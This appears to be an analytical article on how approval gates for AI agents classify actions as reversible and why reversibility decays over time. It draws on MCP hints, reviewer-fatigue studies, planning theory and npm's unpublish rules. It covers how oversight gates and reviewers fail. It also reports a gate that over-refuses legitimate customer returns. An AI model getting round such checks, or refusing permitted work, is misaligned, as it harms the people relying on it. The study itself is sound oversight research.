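# Reversibility of AI Agent Actions as a Property That Changes over Time

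## Why reversible actions skip approval, and what changes after they are taken

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on other software. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe the usual design: a large language model turns a person's goal into a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan through files, databases, websites and other services. Because the model picks the steps, the person delegates much of the decision-making as well as the work. A step that uses something outside the model is a tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, a server publishes a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. A tool might look up the weather or delete a customer's record. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

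An approval gate is a rule that decides whether to run an agent's proposed action at once, hold it for a human, or refuse it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes such gates as the standard safety measure across agent frameworks. Many gates let agents take reversible actions without asking and hold irreversible ones for a human to decide. This classification happens before the action runs, but people often discover a mistake some time later. By then, a colleague may have edited the same file or the backup may have expired, so an action that was reversible at approval may no longer be.

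### Why gates do not ask about every call

The alternative is to ask for approval before every action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, goes partway by recommending that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. Asking every time would be fine for an agent that makes three calls a day, but a long coding session can produce hundreds of prompts. Vorwerck, in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for the AI company Anthropic, reports that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Passi and Singh think that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

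Reviewers also cost money and get tired. In computer security, for example, analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre staff suffer burnout, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*.

The best evidence on delay comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers do not seem to have spent the extra time reading. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's experience. Approval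 of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, but they had no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that approvals rose because the agents improved.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and the testers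 had no project of their own to lose, so careful engineers guarding their own database would probably do better. But these caveats do not explain the decline within a session as easily. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most prompts concern safe commands, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude puts before them, so they do object when there is something to read.

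*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of its 290 reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer.

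*Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that an approval gate tires its reviewer. Each question about a harmless action uses attention that the reviewer will need later for a harmful one. A gate must therefore limit its approval requests, and reversibility is a natural way to choose which actions can skip approval. If people can repair a mistake afterwards, they can review the action then.

### Three rules that rely on reversibility

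The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author attach four hints to the tool. The protocol's reference text defines the hints and their defaults, and a March 2026 post by its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives an example of how a client, the application that runs the agent, might use each one.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Example of client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
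| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds | true | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

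By default, a tool without hints is treated as one that may make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. Clients must also distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only.

None of the hints covers whether anyone can undo a call. The destructive hint comes closest, but it is a rough substitute. Posting a public comment, for example, only adds something, but people may already have read the comment by the time its author deletes it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists what the hints leave out, including who has the authority to restore the old state and how long the means of restoring it last. The hints are also static, because the tool's author writes them once for every future call. An interest group within Model Context Protocol is considering six proposals for changes, and one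 of the open questions listed by the protocol's maintainers is whether clients should evaluate some hints at runtime.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) draws the line more explicitly by requiring every capability to carry a fixed tag, reversible or irreversible. The paper sets rules for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and for the runtime, the software that executes the agent's calls. An irreversible call, such as sending an email or deleting a file from somebody else's storage, needs human approval unless the skill has passed an earlier verification that covers it. Metere makes this exception because asking a human to approve every irreversible call also leads to rubber-stamping. A reversible call runs without human approval, whatever the skill's level of verification. It passes through a buffer, which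 holds the change in memory and then either commits it or rolls it back.

Metere counts an effect as reversible only if the runtime holds a recent snapshot of a single object and can restore it without outside coordination. The buffer commits once the operation has succeeded and the runtime has logged it. This protects well against a write that fails halfway, but much less against a successful write that later turns out to be wrong. By then the snapshot is no longer recent and other people may have used the object, though the capability is still tagged "reversible".

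The third rule sets how much automated monitoring an agent needs while it works, meaning software that flags anomalies and then halts the agent or alerts a person. It comes from *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report the nonprofit Partnership on AI published in September 2025. The amount of monitoring depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, which are its tools, memory and planning ability. The report's table lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and these call for stronger controls. It lists two kinds of action as reversible, which are work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and action through third-party services "with conditional reversibility". The table doesn't specify the condition. An airline that accepts cancellations for 24 hours would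 presumably qualify, in which case the condition is a time limit.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may write and edit files inside the user's project without a check by the classifier, because people can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine.

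### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

An action is reversible at time t if somebody can remove its effects, starting from the state of the world at t, without destroying legitimate later work. It is compensable if nobody can undo it exactly but a further action, such as a refund, can bring about an acceptable state at a bounded cost. Otherwise, it is irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message, which can compensate for a mistaken notification. Its examples of irreversible actions are deleting an account archive and completing a financial settlement.

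The definition of "reversible" covers effects, which can lie far from the object that the agent touched. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, restoring a local file does not retract a release that somebody has already built from it. The definition also applies as of a particular date, whereas several class systems, including *Revisable by Design* (2026), attach the class to the action itself, as if it were a property like file size.

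Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or program undoing the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. Timing matters because an action that meets these requirements can stop meeting them within hours, even though the action itself has not changed.

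### The objection

The objection to exempting reversible actions from approval uses two terms. The detection delay is the time between an action and the discovery that it was a mistake. A dependent is anything that people or programs create or decide based on the action's result, such as a later edit, another program, a message, or someone's travel plans.

1. A gate assigns an action's class when the agent proposes the action.
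2. People discover some mistakes only after a detection delay.
3. Whether they can repair such a mistake depends on whether undoing works at the time of discovery.
4. During the delay dependents accumulate, and the means of undoing may lapse.
5. So a gate can class an action correctly as reversible, let it run without approval, and thereby exempt an action that nobody can undo when somebody needs to.

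Suppose an agent enters too high an hourly rate for an employee on Monday. Until payroll runs on Wednesday, anyone with access to the table can fully undo the error by typing the old number back. When the employee notices the following week, the number can still be changed, but the bank has sent the money, the tax office has received its report, and the employee may have spent the difference. The company can recover the sum from later pay, so the action is now compensable, though recovering the money takes some office work and an awkward conversation. The approval gate correctly classified the action as reversible on Monday, but that classification applied only to the situation at that time.

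The argument's first premise holds for the MCP hints and Metere's tags, since both exist before the call. Claude Code's classifier is a partial exception. Anthropic now gives it the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it evaluates the particular case rather than the type of command. But it still does this before the command runs, and it cannot account for later work that builds on the result.

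Examples of delayed discovery are easy to find. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone noticed. Exempting an action from approval probably lengthens the delay, because it removes the first point at which a person might have noticed a problem. An organisation that also follows the Partnership on AI's scheme will monitor its reversible actions less closely, even though it relies on being able to undo them in time.

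The third premise is close to a truism, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth, a claim about what tends to happen that is true of only some actions. A draft in a private folder may sit untouched for a year and still be as easy to undo as it was on the first day. A change to a database that forty programs read every minute acquires dependents almost at once. The difficulty of undoing an action therefore depends on whether someone discovers the mistake before dependents build up, and the argument as it stands shows only that dependents can build up first.

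Requiring human approval for every action would still be a mistake. If tired reviewers stop 5% of dangerous commands, sending them the reversible actions as well would catch few of the errors and make them worse at reviewing the others. Because current reversibility is a poor test, approval should depend on whether somebody will still be able to undo the action by the time a problem is likely to be discovered.

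### Four ways to lose reversibility

If an agent rewrites the opening of a shared report and a colleague then corrects the budget on page four, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit would erase the correction. This is loss through later writes to the same object. The colleague is a later writer, a person or program that changes the object after the agent did. The undo command still reports success, even though it has erased the later writer's work. Software can detect this problem from the object itself by comparing the current version with the one the agent left, and stop if they differ. Sometimes it can remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's.

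Dependents elsewhere are harder to see. If an agent moves a team meeting to Thursday and three people buy train tickets, the calendar entry looks just as the agent left it. Any program that checks only the calendar will find nothing in the way of moving the meeting back. The cost sits with the ticket holders, and each of them needs a separate remedy. (A later write is strictly speaking a dependent as well, whenever it builds on what the agent wrote. It deserves separate treatment because it sits in the same object, where a program can find it.)

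An action can become irreversible because outsiders have seen its result, even if nothing depends on that result. For example, an agent might put next month's prices on a shop's website, and a competitor might read them before the owner takes the page down. A backup can restore the website to its exact former state, but the competitor will still know the prices. The owner can at most compensate, for instance by changing the prices. Reversibility can be lost this way within seconds, which leaves almost no time to discover the mistake first.

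The means of undoing an action can also run out. For example, an agent moves a folder of photographs to the trash, and the trash empties itself after thirty days. The undo window is the period in which people can still undo an action. It ends at a deadline or with a closing event, such as Wednesday's payroll run. Deadlines are useful because somebody knows them in advance. The guidance in the Model Context Protocol's specification already suggests that a server state in a tool's description how long it keeps data, and gives the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours of inactivity. A gate could read such a deadline before it decides, but it has no comparable way to find out when a colleague will open the report.

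### Actions that a gate classes wrongly from the start

In all four losses, the action was classified correctly when the agent took it. Many errors are simpler, because the agent is wrong about the facts when it acts. Anthropic lists "honest mistakes" among the reasons for dangerous behaviour: the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or thinks a branch of the code is its own when it isn't. If it then deletes the branch, assuming nobody else needs it, nothing changes between the deletion and its discovery.

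A subtler case involves Git, the most common version-control system. Waghmare and Sufi keep a register that classifies tools by reversibility, and it listed the tool that saves a commit, a recorded snapshot of the project, as fully reversible. The documented way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one step. They found that when the user was in the middle of merging two lines of work, the soft reset did not restore everything about the unfinished merge. In that situation the label was wrong as soon as the commit was saved, even though nobody had since changed the project or read the commit from outside.

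The two kinds of failure differ in whether an undo would have worked immediately after the action ran. If it would have failed even then, the gate misclassified the action. If it would have worked then but fails by the time the problem is discovered, the action lost its reversibility in between. The line between the two can be fine. For example, an email that leaves immediately is irreversible from the start, but a mail program that holds each message for thirty seconds lets the sender undo it during that time.

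The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better tool descriptions, closer attention to a call's inputs and a check of the repository's current state all reduce misclassifications, but none of them keeps the train tickets reversible for longer. A gate that classified every action correctly at the moment of execution would still let through the wrong hourly rate on Monday.

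## Classifications that fix reversibility when the action is taken

A gate that classifies actions before they run needs a reversibility test it can apply at that point. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, has such a test. The test is precise enough to support proofs, and it is the best argument for fixing an action's class in advance.

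### The planning definition

Planners describe the world as a set of facts, such as "the package is in the depot". An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, write a[s] for the state that follows when someone takes action a in state s. The action is reversible in s if there is a sequence of further actions, π, for which

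π[a[s]] = s

For example, unloading a package reverses loading it. Morak and colleagues extend the definition from single actions to templates such as "load any package onto any truck". An agent's tool is much like a template, so one proof of this kind would classify all the tool's future calls.

The undo sequence starts from a[s], the state the action has just produced, and must end in s, the state just before the action. Nothing else happens in between. Planners usually also assume that whatever an action does not affect stays as it is. In the loading example, somebody likewise has to unload the same package from the same truck at the same location.

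If the driver sets off for another city after loading the package, unloading it there leaves it in the wrong place. The driver can still reverse the loading by returning to the depot, unloading the package and driving out again, but this takes three steps instead of one.

More generally, let e stand for everything that other people and programs have done since the action. The undo now has to start from e[a[s]]. Returning to s would erase e along with a, so the natural target is e[s], the state in which the others did their work and the agent did nothing. Sometimes that state doesn't exist. If a customer in the other city has signed for the package, the signature depended on the loading, and whoever undoes the loading has to decide what to do about the signature.

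Later activity is often harmless, though, and a result from planning theory helps identify when. Morak and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about actions that one fixed sequence can undo from every state. Such an action, and every step of its undo sequence, can involve only facts that appear in the action's precondition. So if later work leaves those facts alone, the undo sequence still runs and does not disturb the later work. This supports fixed classes, because any number of edits to other files will not affect the undo. But the theorem does not cover what happens when other programs read those facts. If a program reads one of them and sends an email because of it, the undo sequence will still run, but it will not retract the email.

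The theorem also rules out many everyday tools. A call that sets an hourly rate to 40 produces the same table whether the old rate was 30 or 35, so no fixed sequence can restore the old rate without a record of it.

### Uncertain outcomes and costs

In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024) call an action with several possible outcomes weakly reversible if there is a chance of undoing each of them, and strongly reversible if some policy is certain to undo them eventually. In their example, airing a room by opening the door and the window is strongly reversible if the window closes safely once the door is shut, but only weakly reversible if a draught might break the window while someone is closing it. One of their main motives is that "actions identified as reversible are safe to apply", meaning that the agent cannot get stuck by taking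 them. A gate lets reversible actions skip approval for the same reason.

An undo that always works may still have a high cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore compute each action's budget, the most that undoing it could cost, before anyone takes the action. They suggest that an agent treat an action with a small budget as low-risk and ask a human when no acceptable limit exists.

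In their example, an agent shops online. Putting an item in the cart has a budget of 1, because one further step always restores the earlier situation. Placing the order is harder to undo. If the item has not shipped, the agent must cancel the order, find the item again and put it back in the cart, which uses 1 for each step, or 3 in total. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling, which uses 10 and brings the total to 12. Both totals assume that the item does not sell out before it reaches the cart. It may sell out, in which case the agent has to search again, perhaps many times, so no finite budget covers the worst case of undoing an order.

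The model treats "shipped" and "not shipped" as two immediate results of placing the order, although in a real shop the order usually starts out unshipped and ships some hours later. A modeller can therefore account for the passage of time by listing each later situation as a possible outcome and allowing for the worst one. This is the strongest case for fixing reversibility when the action is taken, because a later shipment will not invalidate the decision of a gate that already counts every order as shipped.

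This approach is overly cautious. It treats an order that somebody could cancel for 3 during the first hour as if cancelling always cost 12, so the gate will ask for approval more often than it needs to. The modeller also has to anticipate every later situation, including what other people might do with the result.

That is hard even in small artificial worlds. Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks. They found a finite worst-case budget for reversing 383 of them, and for another 506 they found a way back that always succeeds eventually but has no finite worst-case budget. They proved 158 irreversible, and their tests left 813 undecided. Each benchmark comes with a complete list of possible actions and their effects, which no company has for its own software and staff.

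### Changing the instructions halfway through

*Revisable by Design* assigns every action of a language-model agent to one of four fixed classes. The paper is about how much finished work the agent must discard when a user changes the instructions while it is working.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the world | Reading a file | None |
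| Reversible | An inverse action undoes it exactly | Creating a file (inverse: deleting it) | The cost of the inverse, "typically small" |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket (compensation: cancelling for a fee) | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a financial transaction | The agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions |

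"Idempotent" is narrower here than in the MCP hints, where such a call may change something the first time.

The last column is the paper's Irreversibility Cost Principle. The proof takes the costs directly from the definitions, so the principle is as reliable as the classes. Its practical lesson is sensible, since a more capable model still cannot recall a delivered email. Developers who want flexible agents should instead change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

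The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If nine of twelve tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. Developers can calculate it before the agent starts because it depends only on the list of tools. According to the paper, a run of n steps therefore contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with an unavoidable cost, or three in a run of twelve steps when the ratio is 0.75. But this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that reads two hundred files and sends one email has the same ratio as an agent with the same tools that reads one file and sends two hundred emails.

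A rule called earliest-conflict rollback uses these classes. When new instructions arrive, the algorithm goes through the record of the agent's actions from the beginning, checking only the compensable and irreversible ones, and uses a language model to judge whether each still fits the instructions. It keeps everything before the first action that doesn't fit. From that action onward, it runs the inverse of each reversible action, compensates each compensable one and passes any irreversible one to a fallback routine. The agent then replans the remaining work.

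In one test, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent kept its eight earlier steps, all searches and drafts, compensated for the proposal, and continued planning from there.

The paper proves that this rule picks the cheapest point to go back to, on three assumptions:

1. The work up to a given point fits the new instructions if and only if all the compensable and irreversible actions in it do.
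2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

The first assumption means that the agent has to go back at least to just before the earliest conflict, and the other two mean that going back further gains nothing, which is enough for the proof.

The first assumption leaves out reversible actions, presumably because the agent can correct them at any time. That reasoning holds while their inverses still work. The two assumptions about cost compare the costs of going back to different points, as they stand at a single moment. They don't cover how much more it might cost to compensate for the same action a day later.

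The rule saved a great deal of work in the experiment. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, was the agent in 1,008 runs, with 144 runs for each of seven ways of handling a revision. The tasks were planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. A separate copy of the model scored each result from 1 to 5 against the revised instructions.

| Response to the revision | Average score | Completed steps discarded per run |
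|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 |

Restarting discarded 14.6 times as many steps as rollback and scored about the same. On the same tasks with the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, restarting discarded 13.6 times as many steps, but rollback scored only 2.07, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the revision. Rollback's saving in steps therefore seems to carry over between models, but the quality of the result depends on how well the agent can replan partway through a task.

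The conditions favoured fixed classes in two ways. The revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so there was hardly any detection delay. The tools were also simulated, and the paper does not describe any other person or program using the results.

A further test, with a scripted stand-in for the language model, did vary the timing. As the revision came later, the rollback rule discarded more steps, rising from 0 to 2.10 per run. Old actions were no harder to undo than new ones. The number rose because the agent itself had taken more actions that needed compensation.

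### When another program reads the file

The paper gives creating a file as an example of a reversible action. An agent might create a file of exchange rates for the accounts department at 4 p.m. and get the euro rate wrong. If somebody notices at 4:05, deleting the file fully undoes the mistake. But suppose the company's invoicing program reads the file at 6 p.m. and emails forty invoices. When an accountant spots the error at nine the next morning, deleting the file won't undo the emails.

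The accountant can still delete the file and restore the folder to its state before 4 p.m., but the forty customers will have the wrong invoices. Deleting the file may even make things worse if the invoicing program tries to read it again that evening and stops with an error.

The formal condition for the reversible class is that an action followed by its inverse amounts to doing nothing. Creating a file and deleting it straight away still meets this condition. Here, however, the invoicing run came between the two, and the three steps together amount neither to doing nothing nor to an ordinary invoicing run, because without the agent's file the program would have used the previous day's rates or sent no invoices. To repair the mistake, the company has to send forty corrections and perhaps refund customers who have already paid. By morning, creating the file has become a compensable action,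 and reversing it takes somebody's working day instead of a few seconds.

The agent's record still wrongly lists the action as reversible, so every part of the scheme that relies on the record produces errors. The search for conflicts skips the file because it looks only at compensable and irreversible actions. If the algorithm goes back past 4 p.m. for some other reason, it deletes the file and does nothing further. Under the Irreversibility Cost Principle, the mistake counts as one deletion, and the reversibility ratio is unchanged.

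The example breaks the theorem's first assumption, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The algorithm would also be easy to repair. If somebody changed the file's class to compensable at 6 p.m., the same search would find it and the same rule would apply. The difficulty is learning that the invoicing program has read the file, because the agent's record contains only what the agent did.

### Checking the current state before each call

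A gate can improve on a fixed label by checking the state of the world just before each call. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for customer-service agents. A developer first writes down what it would take to undo a call to each tool. At every turn, the gate reconstructs the current state from the company's database and the agent's previous calls. It then uses five relations to search for a sequence that would undo the proposed call.

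| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes the call exactly | w | None among the airline tools |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| Compensation | Another call undoes it at a named loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
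| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Using a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | The call reaches someone outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

Here w is the developer's confidence in the entry, given as a number up to 1. The airline has no exact inverses because cancelling a reservation and rebooking it produces a new reservation number.

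A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. If undoing a plan takes one step that scores 0.99 and another that scores 0.85, the plan scores 0.85 and the gate allows it. If the plan also includes an email, it scores 0 and the gate blocks it. When the developer is fully confident (w = 1), the gate allows a compensable call only if the loss is 0.20 or less.

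The condition in the second row brings *POLAR* closer than any fixed label to representing reversibility at time t. Suppose a developer writes that passengers can change their baggage until check-in opens. If check-in opens on Thursday, the gate would allow a change on Monday and block the same call on Friday, while an MCP hint would be the same on both days.

The gate checks the condition against the state before the call. Kang and colleagues note that it doesn't simulate the full state that the call would produce or test whether the undo sequence would work. The gate also doesn't recheck a call after approving it, so if check-in opens an hour after a baggage change and makes the change permanent, the gate would not detect this. Adding a later check looks easy, because the developer has already written the condition and a program could evaluate it again every hour. That would help with conditions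 that the company's database records, but not if the traveller has given away a suitcase because the airline confirmed one bag.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. They tested six models in each domain, and the gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six agents did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

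The gate's refusals suggest why. In the shop, it mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which its table lists as external side effects. Customers often ask for these, and an agent that isn't allowed to process them fails those customers. An irreversible call is not necessarily a mistake, but a gate that refuses every irreversible call treats it as one. Asking a person would be better than refusing. *POLAR* has a mode that asks for the customer's consent, but Kang and colleagues withhold that mode's scores because their surviving records conflict.

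Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, a version of the gate accepted only exact inverses. Since the airline has none, this version refused almost every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. Weak agents may do better when something stops them from changing reservations. The benchmark also doesn't show whether anyone could have undone the approved calls a day later, because nobody ran the undo sequences.

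### How many calls are irreversible at once

How much a fixed class misses depends partly on how many tool calls fall in each class. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these judgements from the instructions and the conversation up to each call. Anthropic could not reliably link requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately. Staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. The sample mixes real work with tests and overrepresents long jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to code. Software engineering makes up nearly half of it. The calls come from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since moved into other kinds of work.

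The remaining 99.2% includes many tool calls that only look something up and leave nothing to undo, so it is not the share of changes that somebody can undo.

The figure does support sorting calls by their immediate reversibility. A gate that held only the irreversible calls would stop about one in 125, so a reviewer could give each of them proper attention. The studies of tired reviewers suggest that this is impossible when every call needs approval. The proportion varies widely between agents, however, and one that answers customers' emails all day would need approval for a large part of its work.

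Anthropic did not follow any call forward in time, so the figure does not show how many calls are still reversible when somebody finds a mistake. Suppose that 8 of 1,000 calls are irreversible at once, in line with the measured share, and that 2% of the other 992, a hypothetical rate chosen for illustration, acquire dependents before anyone reviews them. About 28 calls would then be hard or impossible to undo cleanly, and the gate would have held only 8 of them for a human.

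Most of those 20 calls would be correct, and nobody would want to undo them. Others could be compensated for with modest effort. If half of the 992 calls only read data and leave nothing to undo, 2% of the rest is about 10 calls instead of 20, but the late group still outnumbers the immediate one. With all 992 calls counted, the two groups are equal when about 0.8% of the initially reversible calls acquire dependents before review. Whether a particular system is above or below 0.8% cannot be determined from a count of calls judged one at a time.

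## Withdrawing a published software package: npm's rule

Some systems do keep a record of dependents and use it to decide who may undo an action. One is npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, which are bundles of code that programmers build into their own programs. Each release has a version number, and a package that depends on another lists it by name and version. An author can publish a package with one command and withdraw, or "unpublish", it with another. Whether npm accepts the withdrawal depends on the package's age and on who uses it.

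### The left-pad removal

Until March 2016, authors could withdraw any package from npm at any time. The programmer Azer Koçulu had a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. npm decided in Kik's favour, which would normally have left the old versions available, but Koçulu withdrew kik and 272 other packages without warning the developers who used them. One was left-pad, which had about a dozen lines of code and over 15 million downloads, according to *Crafting a Package Deletion Policy* (Denbraver, 2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

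Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 22, npm began to see hundreds of failed installations a minute. The failures spread through chains of dependencies, so a project could break even if it didn't depend on left-pad directly. Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published a working copy of left-pad as version 1.0.0. The errors continued because the large projects Babel and Atom used the package line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. npm eventually republished the original 0.0.3 from a backup, which package authors cannot do themselves. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

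Publishing left-pad had not been a mistake. The harm came from undoing it after thousands of projects had come to rely on it.

### How the rule changed

About a week later, npm began letting authors withdraw only versions less than 24 hours old. For anything older, they had to ask the support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other people's installations. According to InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages*, this rule would have stopped the left-pad removal.

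The time limit for withdrawing a package was still 24 hours in January 2018, but the manual for version 6.5.0 of npm's command-line program gives it as 72 hours. In January 2020, npm let authors withdraw some older packages without asking its support staff, because such requests had become the most common reason for contacting them (npm, 2020). The new conditions, which are still in npm's policy, came from a decision tree that the staff had developed over the years.

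| Rule | Recent version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | The author can withdraw it | The author can withdraw it |
| From March 2016 | Under 24 hours: the author can withdraw it | Support staff decide |
| Since January 2020 | Under 72 hours: the author can withdraw it if no public package depends on it | The author can withdraw it if no public package depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner |

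npm cannot measure directly how much harm a withdrawal would do, so it relies on these conditions as substitutes. A package's age indicates how likely it is that the author published it by accident and that few people have had time to adopt it. Public dependents are the most direct evidence, and Denbraver treats them as proof that a deletion would do harm. Downloads stand in for users whom the registry cannot identify. They are a rough measure, since anyone can inflate them, and npm justifies the figure of 300 only by its experience.

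The single-owner condition is about who has the authority to withdraw a package. If a package had several maintainers, one could withdraw it against the others' wishes, and no staff member would check with them first.

Withdrawals are common. *npm-follower* (Cassano and Bell, 2023) detected 335,325 deleted package versions between July 2022 and May 2023, or about 1,100 a day. Some of these were presumably spam and malware that npm itself removed.

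### One package over time

Suppose a company's coding agent publishes a new package, day-count 1.0.0, at 10 a.m. on Monday. The package counts the working days between two dates, but it gets some public holidays wrong.

For the first few minutes, the company can't withdraw the package. npm now scans new packages for malware before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that the unpublish command does not work until the package becomes available. The company therefore can't withdraw the package until other people can start building on it.

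At 11 a.m. nobody has used day-count, so the company can remove it with one command without breaking anything. Removing it would work less well if the agent had included a password by mistake. According to npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, several thousand mirrors (copies of the registry run by other people) receive every public package within two or three seconds. npm can't make their operators delete the package, so the company would have to change the password however quickly it noticed the mistake.

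On Tuesday at 4 p.m., a programmer outside the company publishes a calendar package that depends on day-count. Only 30 hours have passed, but the company can no longer withdraw day-count on its own. The first public dependent is a closing event, and it can appear at any time. An approval gate that counted publication as reversible for 72 hours would rely on a window that npm does not guarantee.

Now suppose that nobody publishes the calendar package, but two other companies build day-count into their private payroll software on Tuesday. The registry still shows no dependents, so npm will let the owner withdraw day-count on Wednesday regardless of the number of downloads. If the owner does, each company's payroll software will fail the next time the company installs it without a saved copy of day-count.

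After 72 hours, the download limit gives these companies some protection. But a build server, a machine that repeatedly assembles a company's software, could install day-count forty times a day and add only 280 downloads a week. If day-count has one owner and few other users, the owner can still withdraw it.

### Dependents that the registry miscounts

npm recognised the problem of private dependents in 2016. Its announcement of the 24-hour rule includes an invented example in which Charlotte maintains a framework called superfoo. No public package depends on superfoo, but a consultancy called Cool Kids Club has used it for years in private applications. When Charlotte asks to withdraw it, the support staff leave it in place and add a notice that it is no longer supported. The consultancy sees the notice and publishes its own copy, coolfoo, so its applications keep working.

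The example doesn't explain how the staff would have known about the consultancy, but keeping the package available protected the consultancy whether or not they knew. Under the current rule, if Charlotte is the sole owner and superfoo has fewer than 300 weekly downloads, no staff member has to review the request. Cool Kids Club might then learn of the withdrawal when an installation fails. A company that changes code used only by its own programs can search for the programs that call it, but npm has no access to its users' private code.

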